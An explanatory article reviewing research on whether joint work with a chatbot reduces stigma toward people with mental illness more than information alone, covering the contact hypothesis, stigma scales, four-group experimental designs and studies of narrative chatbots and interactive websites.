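# Does Cooperating with a Chatbot Change People's Attitudes More Than Information Alone?

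## What it means to compare cooperation with information

People's attitudes toward a group, a policy or a product often shift after they use a chatbot, a program that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language. The shift could come from the facts the chatbot supplied, the experience of talking with it, or working with it on something. A single session can include all three, so it is hard to tell which caused the shift.

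Suppose a chatbot sends a student a short passage about depression, and she reads it. Another student gets the same passage, but he and the chatbot summarise it together, each correcting the other's draft, as students did in an experiment by Song, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), reported in *From Interaction to Attitude*. Two weeks later, he is more willing than she is to rent a room to someone with depression. This doesn't show that the joint task had an effect, because the two students may have differed from the start. If a few hundred students were randomly assigned to the two tasks, an average difference would show that something about the joint task mattered, but not what. The students who wrote summaries also had to recall the passage, put it in their own words and read the chatbot's replies, so they may simply have learned more from it. Summarising a passage about some other subject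 with the same chatbot might also have worked just as well.

### Terms

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as "someone's general evaluation of a target entity". The evaluation can be favourable or unfavourable, its target can be almost anything, and it may rest on beliefs, feelings, memories or past behaviour. New facts are therefore only one of several ways to change an attitude.

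Public stigma is broader and consists of the negative beliefs, feelings and intentions that people hold toward those with a stigmatized attribute. The sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma in 1963 as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". *Assessment of Public Stigma Towards People with Mental Health Problems* (Liñán-Díaz, Bernat-Adell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public stigma from self-stigma, in which people with a mental health problem come to share society's low view of them. The paper divides public stigma into stereotypes (people with depression are weak), prejudice (fear or anger toward them) and discrimination (avoiding them). One of these can change without the others, so someone may stop believing that people with depression are dangerous and still not want to rent to them.

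Information delivery means giving people facts or arguments that they only have to read or hear. A leaflet does this, and so does a chatbot that sends a passage and waits for the reader to press "next". In a conversation, the chatbot's messages depend on what the person writes. In cooperation, the person and the chatbot also each contribute to one task and share a goal. Song and colleagues' definition of cooperation has the same two parts.

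People can converse with a chatbot without sharing a goal, as when it argues against a conspiracy theory and they defend it. But cooperating with a chatbot nearly always involves an exchange in which its messages depend on what the person wrote. An experiment that compares cooperating with a chatbot to reading a passage therefore changes two things at once, the exchange and the shared task. To separate their effects, researchers would need another group that discusses the passage with the chatbot but has no task to complete.

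### Why joint work might matter

The expectation that cooperation has its own effect comes from research on people. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if it meets four conditions, an idea psychologists now call the contact hypothesis. Equal status means neither side has power over the other in the situation where they meet. Common goals means both sides want the same result and need each other's efforts to reach it. Cooperation means they work toward that result together, without competing. Institutional support means authorities, laws or customs back the contact.

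Applying this hypothesis to chatbots is not straightforward. Allport thought that contact works partly because people learn about the other group, so his hypothesis already includes some effect of information. Also, a chatbot does not have depression and can only present a character who does. Experiments have to test whether working with such a character counts as contact with the group.

### Measuring attitudes

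Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people for ratings. The social distance scale, one of the most common tools in research on mental illness, measures how willing someone is to accept a person in relationships of varying closeness. Link, Yang and colleagues trace it in *Measuring Mental Illness Stigma* (2004) to a scale that Emory Bogardus published in 1925 to study relations between ethnic groups. Song and colleagues used seven items, including having the person as a neighbour, recommending them for a job and trusting them with one's children. Each answer scores from 0 ("definitely willing") to 3 ("definitely unwilling"), so the total runs from 0 to 21, and a lower total means less stigma.

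Such scales are fairly reliable, in that answers to the different items agree with one another. Link and colleagues see two main weaknesses. The first is that people may give the kinder answer because they know that rejecting someone for having a mental illness looks bad. This is a particular worry in a study of attitude change, since anyone who has just read several passages about depression can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The second is that people may not act as they say they would. In the best-known example, people behaved better than their answers suggested, not worse, as one might fear. Tormala and Rucker recount this 1934 study, in which American hotel and restaurant owners expressed much more negative attitudes toward serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when the couple arrived.

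The Attribution Questionnaire covers more aspects of stigma. The version that *Stigma in the context of schools* describes has 27 statements about Harry, a single man of 30 with schizophrenia, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much"). The statements form nine subscales: responsibility (or blame), pity, anger, dangerousness, fear, help, coercion, segregation and avoidance. One fear item, in the form that *Renaming Schizophrenia and Stigma Reduction* reports, is "Harry would terrify me", and a coercion item is about whether the respondent would require Harry to take his medication. Separate subscales give useful detail, but testing each one raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test nine independent subscales at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Real subscales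 overlap, so the true figure will differ, but a significant result on only one of the nine deserves some suspicion.

The feeling thermometer is a simpler measure of attitudes toward political and social groups. People rate a group from 0 to 100. In Pew Research Center's *Partisanship and Political Animosity in 2016*, 0 means "as cold and negative as possible", 50 is neutral, and 100 means "as warm and positive as possible". The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, has used a thermometer since 1970. In *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, Tyler and Iyengar (2023) found that the survey's move from face-to-face interviews toward the internet had exaggerated the growth in hostility between parties, although most of the growth was real. Ten degrees in one study may therefore not equal ten degrees in another,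 and the safest comparisons are between people who answered the same questions in the same way.

A change score is a person's rating after the study minus the rating before it. Someone who goes from 12 to 9 on the social distance scale has a change score of −3, which is an improvement, whereas on a thermometer an improvement is positive. To compare results across scales, researchers compute an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Liñán-Díaz and colleagues follow the usual convention that a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 or more is large. A d may compare one group's scores before and after the study, or the changes in two different groups. The first can be large when the second is close to zero, so it matters which one a study reports.

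### The four-cell comparison

To separate cooperation from information, an experiment can vary each of them independently. That gives four groups:

| | Material about the stigmatised group | Unrelated material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint work with the chatbot | A | C |
| Reading only | B | D |

People in A might summarise a passage about depression with the chatbot, while people in B read the same passage. People in C would summarise a passage on another topic, such as sleep, with the chatbot, and people in D would read that passage. Each letter also stands for the average improvement in its group.

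A minus B is then what cooperation adds to information, because both groups had the relevant passage and only A had the joint task. A minus C is what information adds to cooperation. Comparing B with C ranks the two conditions but doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation or information, because the groups differ in both. People probably have this comparison in mind when they ask whether cooperation or information works better.

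The effect of each ingredient may also depend on the other. Joint work might change attitudes only when it concerns the group in question, or a passage might change them only when people have to do something with it. The test is the effect of cooperation with relevant material, A − B, minus its effect with unrelated material, C − D. Statisticians call this difference, A − B − C + D, the interaction. If it is zero, cooperation adds the same amount whatever the material. If it is positive, the two ingredients together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, they partly replace each other.

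Suppose, with invented numbers, that social distance falls on average by 5 points in A, 3 in B, 2 in C and 1 in D, and that the standard deviation of the change scores is 4 points in every group. Adding cooperation to information increases the fall by 5 − 3 = 2 points, a d of 0.5. Adding information to cooperation increases it by 5 − 2 = 3 points. The interaction is 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1 point, because joint work adds 2 points with the passage about depression but only 1 with the passage about sleep. The 5-point fall in A consists of 1 point that also occurs in D, 1 from joint work alone, 2 from information alone, and 1 that appears only when people get both.

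Even if attitudes in D do not change, researchers need that group to tell whether the effects of cooperation and information depend on each other. Without it, they can still calculate A − B and A − C, but they cannot test for an interaction. If D were 0 instead of 1 in the example, with A, B and C unchanged, joint work would make a difference of 2 points with either passage, and the interaction would disappear. Song and colleagues left D out, reasoning that neither theory nor earlier research gave grounds to expect reading unrelated material to reduce stigma.

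Even with all four groups, testing each pair separately cannot show that cooperation works only with relevant material. Researchers may draw that conclusion when A differs significantly from B but C does not differ significantly from D. In *Interaction effect*, Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) explain that a non-significant difference is not necessarily zero, and that only the interaction test compares the two differences. They found that 93% of 221 neuroscience papers reporting a significant interaction used pairwise comparisons to interpret it.

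### When everyone improves

Studies of attitude change often report a time effect, which means that scores across all the groups changed between the opening and closing surveys. To judge whether cooperation changes attitudes more than reading does, the relevant result is the group-by-time effect, which means that one group changed more than another. When the experiment has only groups A and B, this effect is tested by checking whether A − B differs from zero.

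Everyone can improve for reasons unrelated to either method. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, point out that people's answers may change because they have grown used to the study or because time has passed. People who score unusually high at the start also tend to score closer to the average the next time (regression to the mean). Even when the method is responsible, the improvement may come from something the groups had in common, such as the passage itself.

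A subtler version of the mistake is to test each group against its own starting point and conclude that one treatment is better if only one group improved significantly. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials of two treatments with exactly the same effect, with 30 people in each group. In 37% of the trials, one group improved significantly and the other did not. Comparing the groups directly wrongly found a difference in under 5%. If each group has a probability P of showing a significant change, the chance that exactly one of two groups does is 2P(1 − P), which is 50% when P is one half. With three groups, the chance that some change significantly and others do not is 3P(1 − P), which can reach 75%. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a trial whose abstract claimed an advantage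 for a computer presentation over a written handout based on the change within a group, although the direct comparison in the article was not significant.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find a group-by-time effect as proof that two methods work equally well. If the invented experiment had 25 people in each group, the 5-point fall in A and the 3-point fall in B would each be clearly significant, but the 2-point difference between them would not be. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −0.3 to 4.3 points. The results would therefore be compatible with cooperation adding nothing to the effect of reading, or with it adding more than the 3-point fall among those who only read.

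## What studies of contact between people found about cooperation

The idea that cooperation reduces prejudice grew out of studies of people who had to work or live together. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) describe several from the United States in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*. After the Merchant Marine began to desegregate, white seamen had more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they took with Black crewmates. White police officers who had worked with Black colleagues objected less to having a Black partner or taking orders from a Black officer. A ship depends on teamwork, and FORRT's open textbook chapter *Intergroup Contact Theory* reports that many sailors found they could no longer "afford the luxury" of prejudice.

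In 1951, Deutsch and Collins compared two housing projects in Newark, which put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, with two in New York, which assigned flats without regard to race or personal preference. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours and were more supportive of interracial housing than those in Newark. Tenants in New York could not choose their neighbours, so the difference is less likely to be due to tolerant people seeking out contact. But neighbours don't necessarily cooperate, and shipmates spend a lot of time together as well as cooperating, so these studies gave Allport good reason to expect contact to help but less reason to single out cooperation.

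### Studying with a "former mental patient"

Desforges and colleagues (1991) tested cooperation more directly, in an experiment that chatbot researchers later borrowed from. Mayville and Penn (1998) describe the set-up in *Changing Societal Attitudes Toward Persons With Severe Mental Illness*. The researchers paired each of 95 undergraduates with a confederate, someone playing a part for the researchers, whom they introduced as a former mental patient. The confederate did not know the purpose of the study. In some pairs, both people read a passage about intravenous therapy, then one summarised it while the other checked the summary for errors and omissions. Other pairs took turns reading and summarising but did not correct each other. In the comparison group, the two people sat at opposite ends of a table and studied the passages in silence.

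Among students who were prejudiced at the start, those in both kinds of cooperative pair ended up more accepting of the partner than those who had studied in silence. Couture and Penn (2003), in *Interpersonal contact and the stigma of mental illness*, add that attitudes toward former mental patients in general also improved, and that the students with the most negative initial attitudes changed most. Regression to the mean could explain some of the larger change in those students, but it should have affected the silent group too.

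Since the passage had nothing to do with mental illness, the experiment compared C with D in the four-cell table, with a person in place of the chatbot. Song and colleagues cite this experiment among their reasons for leaving out D. But the 1991 result shows only that joint study did better than silent study, not that silent study has no effect. Without the silent group, Desforges and colleagues could not have attributed any effect to the joint task.

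Something other than cooperation could explain the result. The silent group had neither the task nor any conversation, so a friendly chat might have worked just as well. Working together also gave students information that no passage contained, because they saw a former patient understand a technical text and explain it. The sample was also small. If the groups were equal, each had about 32 students, and the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups would extend about half a standard deviation either way. An experiment of that size could hardly show whether correcting each other's summaries added anything to taking turns.

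### From one partner to the whole group

Someone who likes one former patient may still not want another as a neighbour. According to a 1993 grant abstract from Texas Christian University, in the database Grantome, hundreds of studies had found that people come to like the group member they cooperate with. Few studies had tested whether this liking extended to the rest of the group, and all but two of those suggested that it was unlikely to, even under ideal conditions.

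One reason is that people can treat a likeable partner as an exception. Couture and Penn explain that the partner has to contradict the stereotype, but not so much that people stop seeing the partner as a member of the group. Mayville and Penn imagine an employee with a severe mental illness whose job requires him to cooperate closely with a colleague. The colleague may decide that the employee was hired because of disability law and not because he is good at the job. If their joint work goes badly, the colleague may also blame the employee and his illness, and cooperation could then strengthen the stereotype.

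Desforges, Ratcliff and colleagues (1997), in *Role of Group Representativeness in the Generalization Part of the Contact Hypothesis*, tested whether a partner has to seem representative of a group for cooperation to improve attitudes toward that group. Participants studied cooperatively with a partner who claimed to belong to two equally unpopular groups but was more representative of one. Attitudes improved more toward that group. Because the partner and the task were the same for both groups, liking for the partner, a good mood or a general increase in tolerance cannot explain the difference.

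Later work disagrees about how far the effects of contact spread. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that they typically extend to the entire outgroup. In a 2024 field experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis, however, neither of two kinds of contact generalised fully, according to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* Meeting many members of another group corrected misperceptions about the group, while sustained contact with one person built social and economic ties.

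### Whether Allport's conditions are necessary

In a meta-analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp statistically pooled the results of 515 earlier studies, which included 713 separate samples and 250,089 people from 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact had less prejudice. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.215, on a scale from −1 to 1. This corresponds to a d of about 0.44 if half of the people had contact and half did not.

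Programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions typically reduced prejudice more than other contact did, but contact that did not meet them also reduced it. Pettigrew and Tropp therefore regard the conditions as helpful but not essential. One reason they give is that people tend to like what is familiar, so getting used to members of another group should by itself reduce prejudice somewhat.

They also rated each condition separately in 134 samples where contact was structured, and concluded that the conditions are interrelated and do not act independently. If programmes that have people cooperate also tend to give them a common goal and official backing, comparing programmes cannot show whether cooperation itself mattered.

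### The dispute over the quality of the evidence

Most of the studies in that meta-analysis were surveys, and only 5% assigned contact at random. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reviews 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began. The search for these experiments ran to July 2016.

Their pooled estimate was still sizeable. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.55, and 24 of 27 comparisons favoured contact. But larger studies found smaller effects. The line that Paluck and her co-authors fitted to the results is

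predicted effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error,

where the standard error measures a study's imprecision and shrinks as the sample grows. In a simple two-group experiment with 100 people it is about 0.2, which gives a predicted effect of 0.40. With 1,600 people it is about 0.05, and the predicted effect falls to 0.09. This is the pattern one would expect if small studies with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. The slope was only just significant, though, and the interval around the −0.014 ran from −0.46 to 0.43, so the line does not establish that the true effect is zero.

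The three experiments with analysis plans set in advance had an average effect of 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the rest. In one of the three, Scacco and Warren gave Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria 16 weeks of computer classes, either in mixed groups or with only their own religion. Prejudice did not change. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes increased discrimination compared with taking no class.

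Pettigrew and Tropp, by contrast, reported in 2006 that more rigorous studies found larger effects, and Pettigrew wrote in 2016 that newer research showed the same pattern. The two sides partly mean different things by rigour. The experiments Pettigrew and Tropp analysed had an average correlation of −0.33, equivalent to a d of about 0.7, but most measured attitudes on the same day as the contact. Three studies are too few to settle the disagreement, especially since they also differed from the others in whom they studied and what kind of contact they arranged. Still, the relation with sample size suggests that 0.39 is more of an upper estimate than a best guess.

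Fourteen of the 27 experiments had people cooperate, but none was designed to vary cooperation or any other of Allport's conditions. None concerned mental illness either. The effects were largest for prejudice against people with intellectual or physical disabilities, and the average fell to 0.20 when those studies were excluded. It isn't obvious whether the overall average or 0.20 is the better guide to mental illness.

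### Experiments that varied cooperation

In a field experiment reported in *Types of Contact*, Lowe (2021) randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to play in cricket leagues or to join a control group. He also randomly assigned the players to mixed-caste or single-caste teams, and chose their opponents at random. Playing alongside men of other castes counted as collaborative contact, and playing against them as adversarial contact. Collaborative contact led to more friendships across castes, more efficient trade and less favouritism toward a man's own caste, while adversarial contact generally reduced interaction across castes.

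This is strong evidence that the kind of contact matters. Much of it concerns what the men did, which questionnaire ratings may not predict. Averaging over all contact in the leagues would have hidden two opposite effects. But teammates from different castes shared a goal and also had more friendly time together than opponents did. To isolate the effect of the shared goal, Lowe would have needed men from different castes who spent as much time together without being on a team.

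In a smaller study, *Academic performance, prejudice, and the Jigsaw classroom*, Walker and Crogan (1998) compared the jigsaw classroom with ordinary cooperative learning among 103 children in two schools. In a jigsaw classroom, each child learns one part of the material and teaches it to the others, so no one can finish alone. The jigsaw method significantly improved academic performance and liking of peers, and reduced racial prejudice. With only two schools, differences between classes or teachers could account for some of this. But the comparison is useful because children in both conditions cooperated, and the jigsaw method added the need to depend on one another.

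### Contact against information

Research on mental illness has mostly compared contact with education. In *Lessons From Social Psychology on Discrediting Psychiatric Stigma*, Corrigan and Penn (1999) argued that education may have limited effects because many stereotypes persist despite contrary facts, and that contact works better when people have equal status and cooperate.

Facts change attitudes, though not always in the intended direction. Mayville and Penn describe an experiment in which some participants read that 12.7% of patients with schizophrenia had been violent in the past year, compared with 34.7% of patients hospitalised for drug abuse. These participants rated people with schizophrenia as less dangerous than did participants who had not read this. Other participants read that the risk of violence is above normal during a psychotic phase and about average outside it, which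 seemed to make them more afraid.

Couture and Penn cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Kolodziej and Johnson, which found that attitudes improved by an average of 0.34 standard deviations when students or hospital staff met people with severe mental illness during training. Attitudes appeared to improve most when people had chosen the contact, perhaps because volunteers are more willing to change their minds. Four of the 11 individual studies in Couture and Penn's review that followed people through a period of contact found no significant difference.

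Couture and Penn considered contact more promising than education, partly because it can combine information with a meeting. For the same reason, its advantage over education is little evidence about the effect of cooperation. Someone with a mental illness who gives a talk and takes questions provides facts, a personal story and conversation, but no joint task. *Filmed v live social contact interventions to reduce stigma*, a randomised trial, even counted as indirect social contact a film in which patients and carers described their experiences.

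Song and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no difference in stigma reduction between contact with and without mental illness content. That would make A and C in the four-cell table about equal when the partner is a person. Information could still matter, since people learn about a partner whatever they talk about.

*How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008) tested whether contact might work by increasing knowledge of the outgroup, reducing anxiety about meeting its members, or increasing empathy and perspective-taking. This means checking whether contact changes, say, anxiety, and whether anxiety in turn predicts prejudice among people with the same amount of contact. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) reports that anxiety and empathy, including perspective-taking, had particularly strong effects. This suggests that contact does more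 than convey facts. It doesn't show that cooperation is necessary, because a moving story can also create empathy.

### When the partner is not a person

Some of these routes could exist with a chatbot. Hata and colleagues point out that text chat gives people time to think about and revise what they write, which can make them more confident about the impression they give and so less anxious. They also cite a meta-analysis by Pereira Da Costa and colleagues, who found that live online contact with outgroup members had larger effects than other forms of indirect contact and attributed this to interaction with people who were real or seemed real. Someone who knows that their partner is a program may feel calm because no one is judging them, but may be as nervous as before when they meet a person.

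Representativeness is a harder problem because a chatbot that plays a student with depression belongs, in a sense, to two groups, chatbots and people with depression. The 1997 experiment suggests that attitudes will improve more toward whichever group the chatbot seems to represent. If users mainly see a chatbot, cooperating with it may improve their attitudes toward chatbots more than toward people with depression.

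The students in 1991 could take their partner's grasp of the passage as evidence about former patients, whereas a chatbot's good summary is evidence about software. It is also unclear whether a chatbot can be an equal partner. Hata and colleagues note that people tend to treat AI as a subordinate tool, and that chatbots reinforce this by habitually agreeing with their users. In Song and colleagues' task, the chatbot had the same passage as the student and could have summarised it alone, whereas the children in the jigsaw classroom had to rely on one another for material they had not read.

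## Chatbots and interactive websites that tell stories of mental illness

A chatbot can play a person with depression and tell users a story, without giving them a task to do with it. Researchers call this a narrative chatbot. According to Song and colleagues, earlier research on chatbots and mental illness stigma covered only this kind.

### How a narrative chatbot works

Song and colleagues took their format from earlier studies and told the story in messages of no more than two sentences. The chatbot waits for the user to reply before sending the next message. In one episode, its character, a student called Holly, recalls serving five or six restaurant tables at once and says she can now manage only one. At the end of an episode, the chatbot asks whether the user has had a similar experience or has any suggestions.

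A scripted chatbot may wait for a reply without responding to it, sending the same next message whether the user has written a paragraph of sympathy or just "ok". A chatbot that does this is closer to information delivery with pauses than to conversation. Song and colleagues describe the earlier narrative chatbots as script-based, and they group one of them with recorded videos and online programmes that share information about mental illness. A script does help experimenters, because everyone gets the same story. If the chatbot responds freely, people receive different information, which makes it harder to tell whether the exchange or the content changed their attitudes.

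Replying might affect people's attitudes even when the chatbot ignores what they write. Someone asked for advice has to think about the character's situation and put those thoughts into words, while someone reading a leaflet can skim.

The story can also be about someone else. In *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024), Meng and colleagues built a chatbot called Nova that described Avery, a person with symptoms of depression. Nova told the story over several messages, asked for brief replies along the way, and then asked open questions about participants' experiences and opinions. Meng and colleagues wanted to collect people's views of mental illness, not to change them.

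A similar question can therefore be a measurement in one study and part of the treatment in another. Holly asked users whether they would want her as a teammate for school projects, which is close to an item on a social distance scale. Users who say yes to a friendly character may feel bound to answer similarly in the closing survey, whatever they think of people with depression in general.

### Why a story might reduce stigma

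Fong and Mak (2022), in *The Effects of Internet-Based Storytelling Programs (Amazing Adventure Against Stigma)*, review several explanations of how stories may change attitudes. A story puts an illness in the context of a life, which may help people understand it and feel empathy. People who are absorbed in a story are also more willing to take in its message. Film and printed text can have both effects, so neither explanation depends on the chatbot's questions.

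Other explanations concern interactivity, which lets people choose or respond instead of only reading or watching. Interactivity may put people in a good mood that carries over to how they see an outgroup. It may also make them feel that the responses they choose are their own. If the effect comes from mood, an interactive programme could reduce stigma somewhat even if its content were unrelated to mental illness.

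Fong and Mak also cite work by Corrigan and Kosyluk, who identified three things that make storytelling effective against stigma: the storyteller has lived through mental illness, tells the story in person, and describes both the ups and the downs of recovery. A chatbot can describe the ups and downs, but it has not lived through mental illness and cannot tell the story in person. Telling it in person may not matter much, since studies that Fong and Mak cite found similar effects for live contact and for contact through film or the web, though a film of a real patient still has a storyteller who has lived through mental illness.

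A chatbot may have an advantage over a film because users might form something like a relationship with a character who confides in them. In *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, Lee (2021) compared chatbots that disclosed a lot, a little or nothing about their supposed lives and feelings. Users disclosed more deeply when the chatbot did, and the difference lasted for the whole study. The chatbot's disclosure also made the chats feel more intimate and enjoyable. Lee was not studying stigma, but the result suggests that such a relationship might depend on the chatbot telling its own story rather than someone else's.

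### First-person and third-person stories

Lee and colleagues tested two chatbots in *Exploring Effects of Chatbot-based Social Contact on Reducing Mental Illness Stigma* (2023). One told a story of mental illness in the first person and the other in the third person. The comparison group took a web survey.

Compared with the survey group, both chatbot groups became less likely to believe that people are responsible for their own mental illness, and more willing to help. The first-person group also showed less fear and less desire for social distance. Many in that group felt they had a relationship with the chatbot and chose to reply with empathy.

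The outcomes might split this way because either story can explain how someone became ill, which bears on blame, while fear and social distance have more to do with being near the person. A first-person chat is a little like being near them. However, only a direct comparison of the two chatbot groups could show that the first-person story worked better. Several outcomes were also tested separately, so one of the positive results may be false.

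The meaning of the comparison with the survey group depends on what that group read. If the survey included the same story as static text, the difference between the groups is the effect of adding a chat. If it contained only questions, the survey group had neither the story nor the chat, and a leaflet with the same story might have worked as well as the chatbots. In both cases the experiment supports the claim that a storytelling chatbot can change some attitudes. It supports the stronger claim, that chatting changes them more than reading, only if the survey group read the story. The experiment did not test cooperation, because neither chatbot gave people a shared task.

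In a two-week experiment published in 2024, Cui and colleagues compared four chatbots that differed in how they interpreted users' remarks and in what views they disclosed. The comparison can show whether a chatbot's own stance matters, but not what chatting adds to reading, because every participant chatted. Conversation can also take different forms, and there is no reason to expect a chatbot that takes a clumsy remark as hostile to have the same effect as one that takes it as well meant.

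### A website experiment that filled all four cells

The best evidence on how much interactivity adds to a story comes from an experiment without AI. Fong and Mak randomly assigned 263 people in Hong Kong, most of them university students, to one of four animated websites that each took about 20 minutes. On two sites, a person with a mental illness showed the slights and misunderstandings they faced at work, in the family and among friends. The other two followed someone through an ordinary day. Each story had one version where people chose their actions and responses, and another where they did not.

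This is the four-cell table from the first section, with interactivity in place of joint work. Choosing what to say to a character is not cooperation, but the logic is the same. Fong and Mak measured public stigma with 21 items rated from 1 to 6. These were the average falls:

| Website | Right after | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stigma story, with choices (A) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Stigma story, without choices (B) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
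| Ordinary day, with choices (C) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary day, without choices (D) | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Right after the session, the stigma story made a difference of 0.47 points when people had choices (A − C) and 0.35 when they did not (B − D). Having choices made a difference of 0.19 points with the stigma story (A − B) and 0.07 with the ordinary day (C − D). On average, content made about three times as much difference as interactivity. The falls in both stigma-story groups were significant and remained so a week later.

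Stigma also fell significantly right after the session in C, the ordinary day with choices, though not a week later. The fall was 0.14 points, and D, where people had neither the choices nor the stigma story, showed a fall half as large. Without D, the change in C could easily have been misread as evidence that interactivity reduces stigma by itself. Fong and Mak note that earlier studies had sometimes found improvement in control groups, perhaps because people wanted to give acceptable answers or because the opening survey had started them thinking about mental illness. The change in D was still small, which fits Song and colleagues' assumption that unrelated reading does little.

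Fong and Mak tested whether choices added anything to the stigma story by comparing A with B directly, and found no significant difference (p = 0.09). By chance, people in A began with more stigma than people in B (2.85 against 2.68), but the groups scored almost the same right after the session (2.24 and 2.25) and a week later (both 2.33). Because of regression to the mean, A's 0.19-point advantage in stigma reduction probably overstates the benefit of interactivity. With about 65 people in each group, a small benefit is still possible.

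Testing the interaction between interactivity and content requires all four groups, but Fong and Mak describe the comparison of A with B as such a test. The interaction is 0.61 − 0.42 − 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.12 points, and the difference in starting scores could easily produce a figure that small.

The results were similar for microaggressions, which are everyday slights such as patronising someone or assuming they will not understand things. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average fell by 0.34 points in A and 0.28 in B, and slightly further over the following week. It hardly changed in C and D. The difference between A and B was not significant (p = 0.58).

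For social distance, Fong and Mak found no significant group-by-time effect (p = 0.25) and concluded that the stories had changed beliefs more than willingness to interact with people who have a mental illness. But the average scores they report fell by 0.41 points in A and 0.31 in B, and changed by no more than 0.03 in the other two groups. The falls in A and B are not small, since individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Even if people's answers before and after the session were unrelated, the gap between the changes in A and D would be about three times its standard error, which is normally clear evidence of a difference. The averages and the test result seem inconsistent, so this experiment is weak evidence that stories leave social distance unchanged.

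### Feeling in control and feeling absorbed

Fong and Mak also looked for mediators, the steps through which a treatment has its effect. They asked people how much they had felt in control of what they did on the site (perceived autonomy) and how absorbed they had been (immersiveness). Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for part of the difference in public stigma between site D and each of the other sites. Immersiveness did the same for microaggressions.

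The stigma story seems to have increased both feelings even without interactivity. Compared with D, perceived autonomy was 1.04 points higher on the ordinary-day site with choices and 0.94 points higher on the stigma site without choices, on a five-point scale. People who read the stigma story without choices therefore felt almost as much in control as people who made choices on the ordinary-day site. Immersiveness was 0.53 points higher for the stigma story with or without choices, so choosing responses to the character did not absorb people further.

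The mediation results are also less secure than the comparison of the four sites, because Fong and Mak randomly assigned people to sites but did not randomly assign how absorbed they felt. Their model adjusted for gender but not for people's initial stigma. People who were already sympathetic may have found the story more absorbing and also had lower stigma scores a week later, even if absorption had no effect on stigma.

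### How long the effects last

A week is a short follow-up, and some stories' effects don't last even that long. In *Effectiveness of a Brief Digitized Contact-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health Stigma* (Songco, Dahora and colleagues, 2026), 328 psychology students watched an eight-minute video. Some saw a young adult describe their anxiety, depression and recovery, and others saw someone talk about healthy eating. There was no chatbot and the students made no choices, so the experiment compared B with D. Public stigma fell slightly more among those who saw the personal story, but the difference was gone a week later.

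Fong and Mak's stigma story without choices did better than this: stigma was still 0.34 points lower after a week. It is hard to say why, because their site took more than twice as long to go through, used animation instead of a real speaker, and was tested with a different stigma scale. But interactivity cannot be the reason, since neither group had any.

Songco and colleagues also found a possible harm. Highly distressed students were more likely to judge the videos unhelpful and the speaker hard to relate to, and after watching they were less inclined to seek help from friends and family. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but designers of narrative chatbots should probably check for the same harm, because an average improvement in attitudes toward people with depression could hide a worse outcome for users who are depressed themselves.

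The longest follow-up of a storytelling chatbot concerns attitudes to kidney sales rather than mental illness. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had Americans discuss with a chatbot whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker language model than current ones, and argued for legal kidney markets. Its argument was either utilitarian (about overall well-being), deontological (about moral duties), emotional or narrative. People could reply three times, and the exchange took about four minutes. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Sheen analysed 632 people at the start, of whom 449 answered again after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

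All four kinds of argument increased support right after the chat. Sheen reports that only the narrative arguments remained effective at seven weeks, which sounds like good evidence that stories last. The results at seven weeks, each comparing people with their own starting point, were:

| Argument | Effect size (d) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | 0.22 | 0.045 |
| Utilitarian | 0.19 | 0.08 |
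| Emotional | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Deontological | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The narrative result was just significant at the 5% level and the others were not, but the effects were almost the same size. Bland and Altman warned against inferring from such results that the groups differ, and the group-by-time effect was far from significant (p = 0.77). By eighteen weeks the narrative result was no longer significant either (p = 0.055).

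The comparison with the control group is more informative. Across all four arguments, the chatbot's advantage was 0.42 standard deviations right after the chat and 0.26 a week later. It was 0.14 at seven weeks and 0.13 at eighteen, neither of which was statistically significant. This suggests that most of the effect faded within two months, although a small part may have lasted. These results give no reason to think that stories outlast other arguments.

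Sheen expected the changes to last because a conversation makes people process arguments actively. The experiment could not test this explanation, since nobody read the same arguments without a chat. People in the control group wrote out their own view, and their attitudes did not change (d = 0.04), so the effort of composing a reply was probably not enough by itself. That may not apply to narrative chatbots, because defending one's own position is different from advising someone who is struggling.

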